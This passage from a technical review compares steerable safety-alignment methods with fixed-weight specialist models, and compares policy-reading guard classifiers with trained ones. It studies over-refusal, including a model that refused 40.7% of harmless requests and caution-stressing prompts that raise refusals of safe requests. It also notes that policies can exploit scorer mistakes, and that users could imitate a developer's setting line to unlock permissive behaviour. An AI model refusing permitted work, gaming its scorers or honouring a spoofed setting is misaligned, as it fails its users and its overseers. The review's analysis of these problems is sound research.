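With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, Rewards-in-Context had a better front than five specialists trained by reinforcement learning. It took 153 hours of GPU time, while the specialists took 1,477. But the specialists may have started at a disadvantage. For summaries of Reddit posts, they were trained from a model that had become less faithful to the posts during earlier fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning did not fully fix this. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, Rewards-in-Context had a much lower hypervolume than merged specialists on helpfulness and harmlessness, so its advantage is not reliable.

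### MOC: reinforcement learning with the weights in the prompt

In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) put the weights in the prompt and train the model with reinforcement learning. Their method, MOC, maximizes the weighted reward and adds a penalty when the average rewards are too far from the requested weights. At each step, a small calculation balances the two objectives so that neither dominates the update.

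MOC had a larger hypervolume than five specialists trained on fixed weights. On harmlessness and helpfulness, MOC scored 10.2 and the specialists 9.0. On humour and helpfulness, the figures were 14.2 and 6.8. However, MOC had eleven settings to cover the area that hypervolume measures, while the specialists had five.

MOC also followed its input well, with the balance between its two scores rising in exactly the order of the requested weights. At four random sets of weights not used in training, it mostly did better than Rewards-in-Context. These weights all lay between the extremes covered in training, so this tested interpolation.

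### Conditioning on how much the worst answers matter

A model's average score can be high even when a few of its answers are terrible. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the user choose a fraction $\alpha$, and trains the policy to improve the average score of the worst $\alpha$ of its answers. A smaller $\alpha$ is a stricter safety level. If nine answers score 10 and one scores −10, the mean is 8, but the mean of the worst fifth ($\alpha = 0.2$) is 0.

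To estimate this quantity during training, they use the identity

$$\text{mean of worst } \alpha = \max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \eta - Z)\big]\Big\}$$

where $Z$ is the score of an answer. The best $\eta$ is the score that separates the worst answers from the rest. A small network predicts it for each prompt and level, and the policy improves against that prediction. The policy itself holds five sets of adjustable attention parameters, and another small network converts $\alpha$ into a mixture of them.

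They trained one policy at levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then tested it at the levels in between. They trained each specialist in the table at the exact level where it was tested. The scores measure harmlessness (higher is better), and each is an average over five training runs of a 70-million-parameter model.

| Test level $\alpha$ | Specialist for this level | Conditioned policy | Specialist for 0.1 | Two nearest specialists, predictions mixed |
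|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.58 | 8.54 | 8.48 | 7.20 |
| 0.4 | 8.73 | 8.71 | 8.68 | 8.08 |
| 0.6 | 9.10 | 9.08 | 9.06 | 8.45 |
| 0.8 | 9.21 | 9.19 | 9.14 | 8.54 |

The conditioned policy scored 0.02 to 0.04 below the specialists, much less than the standard deviation of about 0.2 between runs. But the specialist did better in 11 of 12 comparisons across three tasks and four levels. A separate language model acting as judge also picked the specialists' answers more often in 11 of 12, with the highest rate, 56%, at the strictest level for harmlessness. The comparisons share models, so they are not 12 independent tests.

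These specialists also used an older training algorithm. When Liu and colleagues trained specialists with their own algorithm, the specialists usually improved, and the conditioned policy remained slightly behind them. This small positive gap fits the theory, and few studies match the algorithm this closely.

Reducing the policy's capacity widened the gap. With one set of adjustable parameters instead of five, its score fell from 9.19 to 8.68 at the most permissive test level and more than twice as much, from 8.54 to 7.34, at the strictest. Sixteen sets were barely better than five, and 32 were slightly worse.

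However, a user has little reason to steer on this test. The specialist for 0.1 came within 0.07 of the conditioned policy at every level, so a developer could use that specialist for all of them. Steering matters more on another of their tasks, completing film reviews with a positive tone. At $\alpha = 0.8$, the specialist for 0.1 scored 0.79, compared with 0.90 for the conditioned policy and 0.91 for the specialist for 0.8.

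### LambdaMix

The most extensive comparison so far is Karouzos and Aletras's test of their method LambdaMix, from November 2026. LambdaMix trains one adapter per goal, each of rank 8, and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a weight $w$, mix the two adapters accordingly, and have the mixed model write eight answers to each of eight prompts.
2. Score every answer on both goals, and convert each score to a number of standard deviations above or below the average for its prompt.
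3. Add the two converted scores using the same $w$, then standardize the totals over all 64 answers.
4. Adjust the adapters to make answers with high totals more likely, with a penalty for drifting from the base model.

Suppose an answer is one standard deviation above average on helpfulness and two below on harmlessness. At $w = 0.8$ its total is $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$, so training encourages it. At $w = 0.3$ the total is $0.3 - 1.4 = -1.1$, so training discourages it. Both adapters learn from both scores unless one of them has zero weight in the mixture.

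Training cycles through only four target weights: 0, 0.5, 1 and one drawn at random. Each target starts at 0.5 and moves gradually to its final value, and the targets for 0 and 1 are within 0.03 of theirs after 30 of the 500 updates. Most of the eleven weights in the evaluation are therefore interpolations.

Steering requires using $w$ in both the mixture and the objective. On Qwen3.5-9B, the full method moved average helpfulness by 1.93 points and harmlessness by 1.98 over the range of weights. When training varied only the mixture or only the objective, neither score moved by more than 0.18.

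Karouzos and Aletras trained four base models on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of questions that often invite harmful answers. For each model, they used two methods, GRPO and GDPO, each to train five specialists at weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. GRPO combines the rewards before comparing the answers in a group, while GDPO standardizes each reward first, as LambdaMix does. The table gives hypervolume, with both scores rescaled so that −9 becomes 0 and 9 becomes 1.

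| Method | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 0.763 | 0.791 | 0.874 | 0.855 |
| Prompt conditioning | 0.440 | 0.747 | 0.776 | 0.796 |
| Panacea | 0.373 | 0.633 | 0.691 | 0.707 |
| MOC | 0.353 | 0.527 | 0.710 | 0.707 |
| Router over two specialists | 0.784 | 0.758 | 0.760 | 0.766 |
| Two merged specialists | 0.624 | 0.737 | 0.743 | 0.748 |
| Five GRPO specialists | 0.471 | 0.756 | 0.740 | 0.750 |
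| Five GDPO specialists | 0.463 | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.752 |
| Base model | 0.367 | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.697 |

LambdaMix beat both sets of specialists on every model. The only method with a higher hypervolume was the router, and only on Olmo 3 7B. LambdaMix also took less compute to train than any method that uses specialists.

| Method | Training runs | Sampled answers | Adapter parameters (Qwen3.5-9B) |
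|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1 | 32,000 | 13.2 million |
| Prompt conditioning | 1 | 32,000 | 6.6 million |
| Two merged specialists | 2 | 64,000 | 13.2 million |
| Router over two specialists | 3 | 96,000 | 19.9 million |
| Five specialists | 5 | 160,000 | 33.1 million |

LambdaMix is the best choice among these systems as they stand. The rest of the data makes it less clear whether one shared model is better than several specialists in general.

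### Why the specialists lost

On Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix at equal weights scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness, higher on both than any of the ten specialists, including the two trained only for helpfulness. A steerable model can't beat the best possible specialist at that specialist's own objective, because the amortization gap is never negative, so these specialists were probably far from the best possible.

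The training objective includes a penalty for drifting from the base model, but the reported scores leave it out. A policy that drifts further could therefore score higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness and still be worse on the full objective. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem with CLP by including the penalty in their results.

The specialists also had less capacity, since each used one adapter of rank 8 while LambdaMix used two. An additional experiment shows how much this difference could matter. Karouzos and Aletras trained the LambdaMix architecture on Qwen3.5-9B with $w$ fixed at 0.5. The resulting two-adapter specialist had a hypervolume of 0.820.

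The better set of ordinary specialists scored 0.741 and LambdaMix scored 0.874, so this one fixed-weight policy accounts for 60% of LambdaMix's lead. It was evaluated at eleven mixtures of its adapters, but its helpfulness varied by less than 0.12 and its harmlessness by less than 0.17, so it behaved almost like a single policy.

In fact, it seems to have been better than LambdaMix at equal weights. For a single policy, hypervolume is just the product of the two rescaled scores. For LambdaMix at $w = 0.5$ this is

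$$\frac{5.586 + 9}{18} \times \frac{8.487 + 9}{18} = 0.787$$

The fixed-weight policy's small spans imply that it covered at least 0.805 at every mixture, including the equal mixture it was trained for. The average of its two raw scores must also have been at least 0.1 points higher than LambdaMix's. So at equal weights, a specialist with the same architecture as LambdaMix scored higher.

This makes sense because all 32,000 of the fixed-weight policy's sampled answers used equal weights, compared with only about 8,000 of LambdaMix's. LambdaMix came close with a quarter as many, which suggests that much of what it learned at other weights carried over to equal weights. The remaining 40% of its lead in hypervolume comes from offering a range of balances instead of one. Five specialists with two adapters each would also offer a range, but nobody has trained them.

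The starting values of the adapters may matter as well. An adapter changes the model by the product $BA$, and $B$ starts at zero. With a learning rate of one in a million that decays over 500 updates, the entries of $B$ typically move by no more than a few ten-thousandths, so the size of $A$ largely determines how far the model can change. LambdaMix draws the entries of $A$ from between −0.35 and 0.35. In Karouzos and Aletras's version of Panacea, those entries are typically about 0.02 in size, and the strengths start at zero. This version scored 0.691 on Qwen3.5-9B, barely above the base model's 0.685, so it may not have had enough training. Specialists whose adapters started small would have been similarly limited.

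Their version of MOC did even worse, scoring below the base model in two of the four cases. He and colleagues, who had trained MOC with a different algorithm and rank-64 adapters, found that it outperformed its specialists. The ranking of these methods evidently depends a lot on how each is set up.

The specialists' results on Olmo 3 7B are also hard to accept. Merging starts with GDPO adapters trained at weights of 0 and 1, so the two ends of its range should match two of the specialists. But helpfulness rose steadily by 2.95 points across the merged models and varied by only 0.53 among all five GDPO specialists, so the two sets of results can't come from the same adapters. The merged models' hypervolume of 0.624 is probably a better estimate of what specialists can achieve on Olmo than the specialists' own 0.463.

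### Prompt conditioning at equal size

Prompt conditioning is a fairer comparison in size because it uses one rank-8 adapter, like each specialist, and the same 32,000 answers. It beat the better set of specialists on the two larger models and lost to it on the two smaller ones.

At equal weights on Qwen3.5-9B, the steerable model scored 5.38 for helpfulness and 8.16 for harmlessness, while the GDPO specialist for that weight scored 5.04 and 7.75. The steerable model did better on both, so the measured gap is negative when each policy has the same budget. Learning from several weights may have helped. But its prompt also contains a line that names helpfulness and harmlessness as priorities, which could improve the answers whatever numbers the line contains. Giving the specialists the same line with fixed numbers would test this.

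Prompt conditioning was a weak safety control. On Qwen3.5-9B, moving the weight from one end to the other changed helpfulness by 0.30 and harmlessness by 0.38, about a sixth and a fifth of the respective changes with LambdaMix. The scores also changed little on the two smaller models. On Qwen3.6-27B, harmlessness changed by 1.21, more than it did across either set of specialists, but helpfulness changed by only 0.42. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that larger models respond better to weights in the prompt. Longer training might also help, since these policies had only 500 updates.

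A high hypervolume on this task is therefore weak evidence that a model can be steered, because a policy that gives good answers but ignores its steering input can score higher than a set of mediocre specialists.

### How counting settings can mislead

The conditioned policies' eleven settings, against five for each set of specialists, could inflate their hypervolume. Suppose two methods have exactly the same front, $y = 1 - x^2$, with the reference point at zero. Each tested setting covers the rectangle below and to the left of it. With $n+1$ evenly spaced settings, the total area is

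$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{i^2}{n^2}\right)$$

Five settings give 0.531 and eleven give 0.615, while the whole area under the curve is 0.667. A method tested at eleven settings would therefore lead one tested at five by 0.084, even if their policies were equally good.

We can check whether this explains LambdaMix's lead. Suppose a developer trained more specialists, and their scores stayed within the range of the existing five. The most they could achieve is to match the highest helpfulness and the highest harmlessness of the set at the same time. The added area would then be at most the product of the two spans. For the GRPO specialists on Qwen3.5-9B, the spans are 0.799 and 0.664 in raw points, so the limit is

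$$\frac{0.799}{18} \times \frac{0.664}{18} = 0.0016$$

The limit for the GDPO specialists is 0.0009, far smaller than LambdaMix's lead of 0.133, so the number of settings hardly matters here. The limit is also below 0.003 on the other three models.

The number of settings may affect MOC's lead in hypervolume. On average, the five specialists in He and colleagues' comparison were 1.11 points apart in harmlessness and helpfulness. If the specialists were evenly spaced on a straight diagonal front, using eleven instead of five would have raised their hypervolume by about 0.2, compared with MOC's lead of 1.2. The effect could be larger if the front were strongly curved.

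It may also matter on LambdaMix's two other tasks. In one, the model must solve maths problems correctly while following instructions about format or length. In the other, it must rewrite a comment to remove clues about the author, such as age or occupation, while keeping the wording. By the same argument, the last column gives the most that additional specialists could add.

| Task and base model | LambdaMix | Better specialist set | LambdaMix's lead | Most that extra specialists could add |
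|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Olmo 3 7B | 0.529 | 0.450 | 0.079 | 0.058 |
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | 0.656 | 0.593 | 0.063 | 0.006 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.810 | 0.695 | 0.115 | 0.058 |
| Maths, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.890 | 0.830 | 0.060 | 0.189 |
| Rewriting, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.386 | 0.426 | −0.040 | 0.004 |
| Rewriting, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.446 | 0.441 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

On the maths task with Qwen3.6-27B, the specialists' scores are so spread out that a few more specialists might have closed the gap. On the rewriting task with Qwen3.5-9B, the specialists scored higher. LambdaMix improved to 0.438 without separate standardization of each reward, which put it 0.012 ahead of the GRPO specialists, but that lead amounts to only one or two of the test's 111 comments.

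### What the scores leave out

LambdaMix's harmlessness test uses the same scoring models for the training rewards and the final grades. A policy can therefore improve its grade by exploiting the scorers' mistakes, and a policy that trains more effectively will find more of them. This is less of a problem in the maths task, because a program can check the answers. Liu and colleagues checked their results with a judge that had no role in training, so their small gap is more convincing than its size alone would suggest.

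Mean scores also hide rare failures, as limits on average cost do. A developer choosing a safety level would want to know the rate of harmful answers at each weight, which hypervolume does not measure.

A steady trend in the mean also doesn't guarantee the right behaviour on a particular question. Karouzos and Aletras show LambdaMix's answers to a question about manipulation techniques in marketing. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model declined to list techniques and scored 10.6 for harmlessness. At equal weights, it explained how sellers create false urgency, and the score fell to 5.8. With all the weight on helpfulness, the score was 7.8, so the balanced setting scored as the most harmful of the three.

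The LambdaMix results don't include how much the scores vary between repeated training runs. The lead over the specialists on Qwen3.5-9B is large enough that it is probably not due to chance. The positive gap at equal weights is much smaller, and a second run could reverse it.

### The missing experiment

A matched experiment would give every specialist the same two adapters, starting values and training algorithm as LambdaMix, and change only whether $w$ varies during training. Five specialists with 32,000 answers each and another five with 6,400 each would cover both kinds of matched budget. With LambdaMix included, the total would be 224,000 sampled answers. Karouzos and Aletras already used 320,000 on the two sets of specialists for each base model, so this amount of sampling is feasible, although measuring a gap as small as the one Liu and colleagues found would take several repetitions.

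The evaluation should compare the policies at each of the five weights separately, with the drift penalty included, before combining the results into a hypervolume. It should also count harmful answers with a judge not used in training, on enough difficult prompts at the strictest setting to detect rare failures. The fixed-weight run on Qwen3.5-9B provides the specialist for the middle of the range. The most informative specialist to train next would be the one for $w = 0$, where harmlessness has all the weight, because the theory and the control experiments both suggest that sharing does the most damage at the strict end.

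## Safety rules given in words: a model that reads the policy or a model trained for it

Most developers set a deployed model's safety level with written rules, not preference weights. They put these rules in the system prompt, which the model reads before the user's message. Suppose two services run the same model. One serves hospital clinicians, and its rules let the model state exact drug doses, including toxic ones. The other serves children aged 8 to 12, and its rules forbid stating doses and require the model to direct the child to an adult, or to emergency help if someone has already swallowed tablets.

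Suppose a user of each service asks how much paracetamol is too much for a ten-year-old. The clinician should get a figure by body weight rather than a refusal. The child should get the referral without a figure, but not a bare refusal, because the child may need help quickly. The word "strict" alone doesn't specify both of these answers, but a written rule can.

### Training a model to follow a configuration

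Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, trained models to follow such rules, which they call safety configurations. One of their examples, for a game developer, allows blood and dead bodies but no severed limbs. The training has five steps:

1. **Write configurations.** They define eight kinds of risk, such as violence and privacy violations. Each configuration permits some subset of them, which gives $2^8 = 256$ possibilities, and ten text templates turn these into 2,560 configurations.
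2. **Match them to prompts.** A classifier labels the risks in each of almost 40,000 prompts. A program then pairs each prompt with four configurations, chosen so that some permit everything the prompt involves and others forbid part or all of it.
3. **Collect answers.** GPT-4o and a copy of it with most refusals trained away answer each prompt under various configurations.
4. **Score the answers.** An answer gets a small error $\alpha$ for each permitted risk it contains, a medium error $\gamma$ if it doesn't address the question, and a large error $\beta$ for each forbidden risk.
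5. **Train.** The model first learns to copy good answers. It then learns from 122,000 pairs to prefer the answer with the lower error.

With invented values of $\alpha = 0.1$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 3$, the penalty for stating the toxic dose is 0.1 under the clinicians' rules and 3 under the children's, while the penalty for refusing is 1 under both. The preferred answer therefore changes with the configuration, and the model has to read it to get both right. One weakness is that a vague answer without a dose would receive no penalty if the judge accepted that it addressed the question, so the clinicians' model could learn to be evasive.

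### A score for helpfulness and compliance

To evaluate the result, a judge gives each answer a helpfulness score $h$ between 0 and 1, and a compliance score $f$ of 1 if the answer follows the configuration or −1 if it doesn't. The CoSA-Score is the average product over all $n$ answers:

$$\text{CoSA-Score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i f_i$$

Suppose giving the clinician the dose has a helpfulness score of 1 and giving the child a referral has a score of 0.5. A model that does both averages 0.75. A model that refuses both users scores 0. A model that gives both users the dose also scores 0, because the points it gains on the clinician's answer cancel the points it loses on the child's.

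The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o. The new configurations involve weapons, drugs or sexual content, which Zhang and colleagues left out of the training data.

| Model | Configurations | CoSA-Score | Helpful and compliant | Helpful but in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rules in prompt only | familiar | 0.182 | 23.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama, rules in prompt only | new | 0.091 | 14.7% | 2.9% |
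| Llama, trained on configurations | familiar | 0.408 | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| Llama, trained on configurations | new | 0.293 | 42.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o, rules in prompt only | familiar | 0.264 | 32.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o, rules in prompt only | new | 0.212 | 28.7% | 1.8% |

The trained model's score drops from 0.408 on familiar configurations to 0.293 on new ones, but the untrained models also do worse on the new ones, so those tests are probably harder for all models. Training raised Llama's score by 0.226 on familiar configurations and 0.202 on new ones, so 89% of the gain carried over. For another version of Llama, 68% carried over.

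In the score, one harmful answer cancels one useful answer, which many developers wouldn't accept. On new configurations, training added 28.1 percentage points of helpful, compliant answers and 5.1 points of violations. A developer who considers a violation more than about 5.5 times as bad as a useful answer is good would prefer the untrained model. On familiar configurations, that threshold is 8.8 times.

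The method also worked on five configurations written by human experts, in a test with 200 prompts and human judges. The trained model gave helpful, compliant answers to 77.0% of the prompts and helpful answers that broke the rules to 8.0%. Its average score on four tests of general ability fell only slightly, from 75.2 to 74.3. But nobody trained a specialist model for any of these configurations, so the experiments don't measure the gap between one adjustable model and several fixed ones.

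Making the model apply the rules explicitly may help. *Beyond Static Alignment* (2026) trains a model to name the risk in a request and look up the action the policy prescribes before answering. Without these steps, helpfulness rose by 10.0%, but safety fell by 3.3% and the CoSA-Score by 11.4%.

### Refusing too much and allowing too much

A model's earlier training strongly affects which of the two errors it makes. GPT-4o and the copy with most refusals trained away were given the same rules, but each stayed close to its default behavior. With the familiar configurations in its prompt, GPT-4o broke the rules in 0.8% of its answers but was helpful and compliant in only 32.8%. The copy broke the rules in 24.1% and was helpful and compliant in 51.9%.

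Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated a model's willingness to refuse from its ability to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones. Let $H$ be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and $F$ the share of safe ones. The function $z$ converts each share to a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Then

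$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ means more refusals of every kind.

Across 13 models, $c$ averaged 0.553 when the system prompt stressed answering and 0.302 when it stressed refusing. For a model with $d' = 2.4$, this change would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from 4.0% to 6.7%. The prompts had much smaller and less consistent effects on $d'$. More explicit prompts also increased refusals without reliably improving discrimination. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) likewise found that system prompts stressing safety worsen over-refusal.

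A general instruction to be cautious is therefore a poor way to set up the children's service. The model would refuse more questions of every kind, when the service needs it to decide differently about drug doses. However, the study's prompts set broad priorities, and the same requests counted as unsafe under all of them, so the results don't show how well models follow detailed rules for one service. The three most advanced models answered only 28 to 30 requests under each prompt.

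*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 models ($r = -0.03$). One of them, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. Because one error rate is a poor predictor of the other, a developer has to measure both under each set of rules.

### Classifiers for a fixed policy

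The comparison with specialists that is missing for chatbots exists for guard models, which check requests or answers for violations. Some guards learn one fixed policy during training, while others read a policy in the prompt. Researchers often report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are violations) and recall (the share of violations that the guard flags). Flagging too much lowers precision, and allowing too much lowers recall.

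OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two models that reason from a supplied policy. One test gave them several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if they labeled it correctly under every policy. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score only about 47%. On two public moderation datasets, the larger model had F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3%.

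OpenAI also observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, though it gives no figures for the difference. It recommends considering a dedicated classifier for more complex risks.

In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier for one policy with 14 categories of harm, using about 60,000 labelled records and another 107,000 that a larger model had scored. They then gave the same policy to other models in a prompt. One of these was the guard from *Shieldstral* (2026), a small Mistral model that answers a yes-or-no question about the content with a probability. The last two columns of the table show the share of harmful items each model caught when it could flag at most 5% of safe ones.

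| Model | Compute per item | F1, requests | F1, responses | Requests caught | Responses caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, trained for the policy | 1.0 | 88.8% | 89.0% | 78.6% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.3 | 88.5% | 80.3% | 46.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2 | 86.1% | 78.6% | 66.1% | 39.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 3.2 | 74.7% | 64.7% | 62.3% | 31.0% |
| Shieldstral | 2.0 | 73.5% | 71.0% | 40.4% | 65.7% |

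The specialist was the most accurate and the cheapest to run. Its lead was largest under the 5% limit, where the closest policy-reading model on requests, Qwen3.8-27B with less reasoning, scored 70.6%. But the developers of Iris also built this benchmark. On public datasets, after they removed items whose labels conflicted with the policy, Iris scored 94.1% on requests and DeepSeek 94.0%. They used DeepSeek to help choose which items to remove, which may have favoured it. It is therefore uncertain whether the specialist is more accurate on ordinary requests, though it is clearly cheaper to run.

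### Classifiers that have to follow new rules

A fixed-policy guard does badly when the rules change. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) introduces DynaBench, a benchmark built from business rules such as "Do not give discounts" and from rules stricter or looser than usual safety standards. For example, a medical service may want to block sexual content but allow discussion of anatomy. None of the rules in the 543 test dialogues appear in the training data.

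GuardReasoner-8B, a guard trained on standard harm categories, had an average F1 of 81.5% on six familiar safety benchmarks but only 22.0% on DynaBench, which tests new rules. DynaGuard-8B, which reads the policy, scored 81.1% on the familiar benchmarks and 73.1% on DynaBench.

Hoover and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison that nearly matches budgets. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on standard safety data, on DynaBench policies, or on an equal mixture of the two. They then trained each version with reinforcement learning on 11,000 examples.

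| Training examples | F1, familiar harms | F1, new rules |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 safety | 79.6% | 33.3% |
| 40,000 policy | 68.0% | 75.4% |
| 40,000 mixed | 77.2% | 66.7% |
| 80,000 mixed | 74.5% | 71.8% |

With the same total number of examples, the mixed model scored 2.4 points below the safety model on familiar harms and 8.7 points below the policy model on new rules. With 40,000 examples of each kind, the gaps were 5.1 and 3.6 points. The theory predicts small positive gaps like these. But the mixed model's score on familiar harms fell when its training set doubled, so differences of two or three points may be noise.

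The new rules in DynaBench still come from the same project as the training rules. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on a second collection, AdaptiveSafety, in which the guard must decide whether an AI agent's recorded actions broke a policy of up to 100 rules. The table shows separate rates for the two errors, calculated from those results.

| Guard | AdaptiveSafety: wrongly flagged | AdaptiveSafety: missed | DynaBench: wrongly flagged | DynaBench: missed |
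|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 3% | 18% | 21% | 25% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 45% | 27% | 9% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 6% | 9% | 25% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, fixed categories | 8% | 74% | 0% | 98% |

Each policy-reading guard was more accurate on the collection its developers had built. AdaGuard was 89.5% accurate on AdaptiveSafety and 76.8% on DynaBench, while DynaGuard was 64.1% accurate on AdaptiveSafety and 80.1% on DynaBench. The guard with fixed categories caught only six of the 267 violations in DynaBench, even with the policy in its prompt.

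GPT-5.2's errors show that giving a model a policy doesn't make its strictness consistent. It was far too strict on AdaptiveSafety, where it wrongly flagged 42% of acceptable records, and more permissive on DynaBench, where it missed a quarter of the violations. A single accuracy figure wouldn't show this difference.

Training a guard on more policies helps mainly with similar policies. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding policies from one domain raised a small guard's score on that domain's test cases from 64.8 to 70.3, with much smaller gains on DynaBench and another benchmark. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 75.8% on DynaBench for a model that scores answers under changing safety rules. DynaGuard-8B got 73.1% in its developers' tests and 77.3% in Feng and colleagues' tests, so we can't rank these systems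 by differences of a few points.

### Longer policies and exceptions

A guard model trained on long policies can still be accurate when a policy has many rules. AdaGuard-8B was right 88.4% of the time on policies with 51 to 100 rules. Exceptions and unfamiliar terms seem to be harder to handle than length.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) asked models to list every rule that a conversation broke, usually about six. At the first level, policies had about 16 independent rules. The second level added exceptions and conditions, and the third rewrote everything using invented concepts. GPT-5.5 listed exactly the right rules in 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9% of cases at the three levels, while gpt-oss-safeguard-120b did so in 38.6%, 2.0% and 0.2%.

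When gpt-oss-safeguard judged one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions already attached, its result at the second level rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. It could therefore apply many individual rules but couldn't combine them. This method takes a lot of compute, because policies at that level have about 29 rules and each needs its own judgement. It also helped much less with invented concepts, where the model got only 8.0% of cases exactly right.

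A chatbot has the harder job of obeying its rules while it writes. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay, such as words to include or avoid. By 80 rules, no model produced an essay that followed them all. Even a model that follows each rule 99% of the time would satisfy all 80 in only 45% of essays. Safety policies should be easier in this respect, because most of their rules don't apply to any one question.

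### What a written rule can't set

With written rules, a developer can add a service in minutes without training a model for it. But the developer can't write "give a harmful answer at most once in 1,000" and expect the model to keep to that rate. The developer has to test the model to find its actual rate. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of answers break the rules, a developer needs about 300 test answers with no violations. Every new policy and every significant change of wording needs a test like this.

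Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. If the children's service forbade "medical advice" instead of "drug doses", the model might also stop telling children to get emergency help. Words for the level of strictness are also ambiguous. Shieldstral's training prompts describe the standard as strict, moderate or lenient depending on the dataset. For example, they use "strict" for attempts to trick a model and "lenient" for judging the quality of responses. The model may therefore learn to associate "strict" with a type of content as well as with a lower tolerance for harm.

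In *MOSAIC*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider instructions in ordinary language too weak a control. They train a few special input tokens for each safety constraint and leave the rest of the model unchanged. A developer can combine these tokens freely, but each new constraint needs its own training, so the method lacks the main advantage of written rules.

A guard that returns a score can restore some numerical control. The developer uses labelled conversations from the service to choose the score above which the guard flags an item. This sets the share of safe items that the guard flags by mistake, but doesn't directly limit the number of harmful answers that get through. When Ovalle and colleagues raised the limit on false alarms from 5% to 10%, the share of harmful requests that Iris caught rose from 78.6% to 88.6%.

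The same change raised DeepSeek's share from 46.6% to 87.3%. Like other reasoning models, it gives most items a probability close to 0 or 1, so permitting slightly more false alarms can let it catch many more violations. Shieldstral reads a policy and returns a usable score without writing out its reasoning, but at the 5% limit it caught only 40.4% of harmful requests. The children's service could use a lower threshold than the clinicians' service, but each would have to choose its threshold by testing the guard on its own rules.

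## Whether the permissive setting belongs in the same model

Average scores don't show who can reach each safety level. A conditioned model uses the same parameters for its most permissive and strictest behaviour, so only the setting prevents a user at the strict level from getting the permissive behaviour. A specialist trained for the strict level may not have that behaviour at all.

### What a wrong setting can release

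Take the children's service from the previous section, and suppose it runs on a conditioned model that also serves clinicians. Let $h_{\text{strict}}$ be the share of children's questions that get a harmful answer at the strict level, $h_{\text{perm}}$ the share at the permissive level, and $\varepsilon$ the share of questions that the system processes at the permissive level by mistake or through misuse. The service's actual rate of harmful answers is then

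$$h = (1-\varepsilon)\,h_{\text{strict}} + \varepsilon\,h_{\text{perm}}$$

If a model gave harmful answers to 1 in 10,000 questions at the strict level and 1 in 20 at the permissive level (both rates are invented), using the permissive level by mistake on one question in 1,000 would raise the strict rate by half, to 1.5 in 10,000. To keep the increase below 10%, the developer would have to get the setting right on all but about one question in 5,000. Better training at the strict level wouldn't help, because the extra harm comes from the permissive level.

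Separate models solve the problem only if the children's service can't reach the permissive one. Otherwise, a program that chooses between specialists can send a child's question to the clinicians' model, with the same result. If the permissive model runs on servers that the children's service has no credentials to use, for example, $\varepsilon$ is zero for that service, whatever a user types and however badly its own software fails.

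A developer can get some of this protection with a conditioned model by controlling how the setting reaches it. If the level is a line of text in the prompt, the model has to distinguish the developer's line from a user's imitation of it. If the level is a number that mixes two adapters, as in LambdaMix, the server can read it from the customer's account, and nothing in the conversation can change it directly. This works only while the developer runs the server. Anyone who downloads the weights can choose the setting, and the developer can't take the permissive level back.

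The case for strict specialists is also weaker because training a model to refuse doesn't necessarily remove what it knows. Zhang and colleagues made their permissive copy of GPT-4o by training away most of its refusals, so the original model still had the knowledge despite those refusals. A strict specialist built from the same base model as a permissive one probably keeps much of the same knowledge. It is harder to misuse than a model with a permissive setting, since someone would have to retrain it or get around its refusals, but it could still do harm if it leaks.

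### Testing and repairing one model or ten

The argument for keeping the permissive setting in the same model is that it reduces upkeep. A developer has one set of weights to test, monitor and repair, rather than ten sets for ten specialists, although some of the testing is the same either way.

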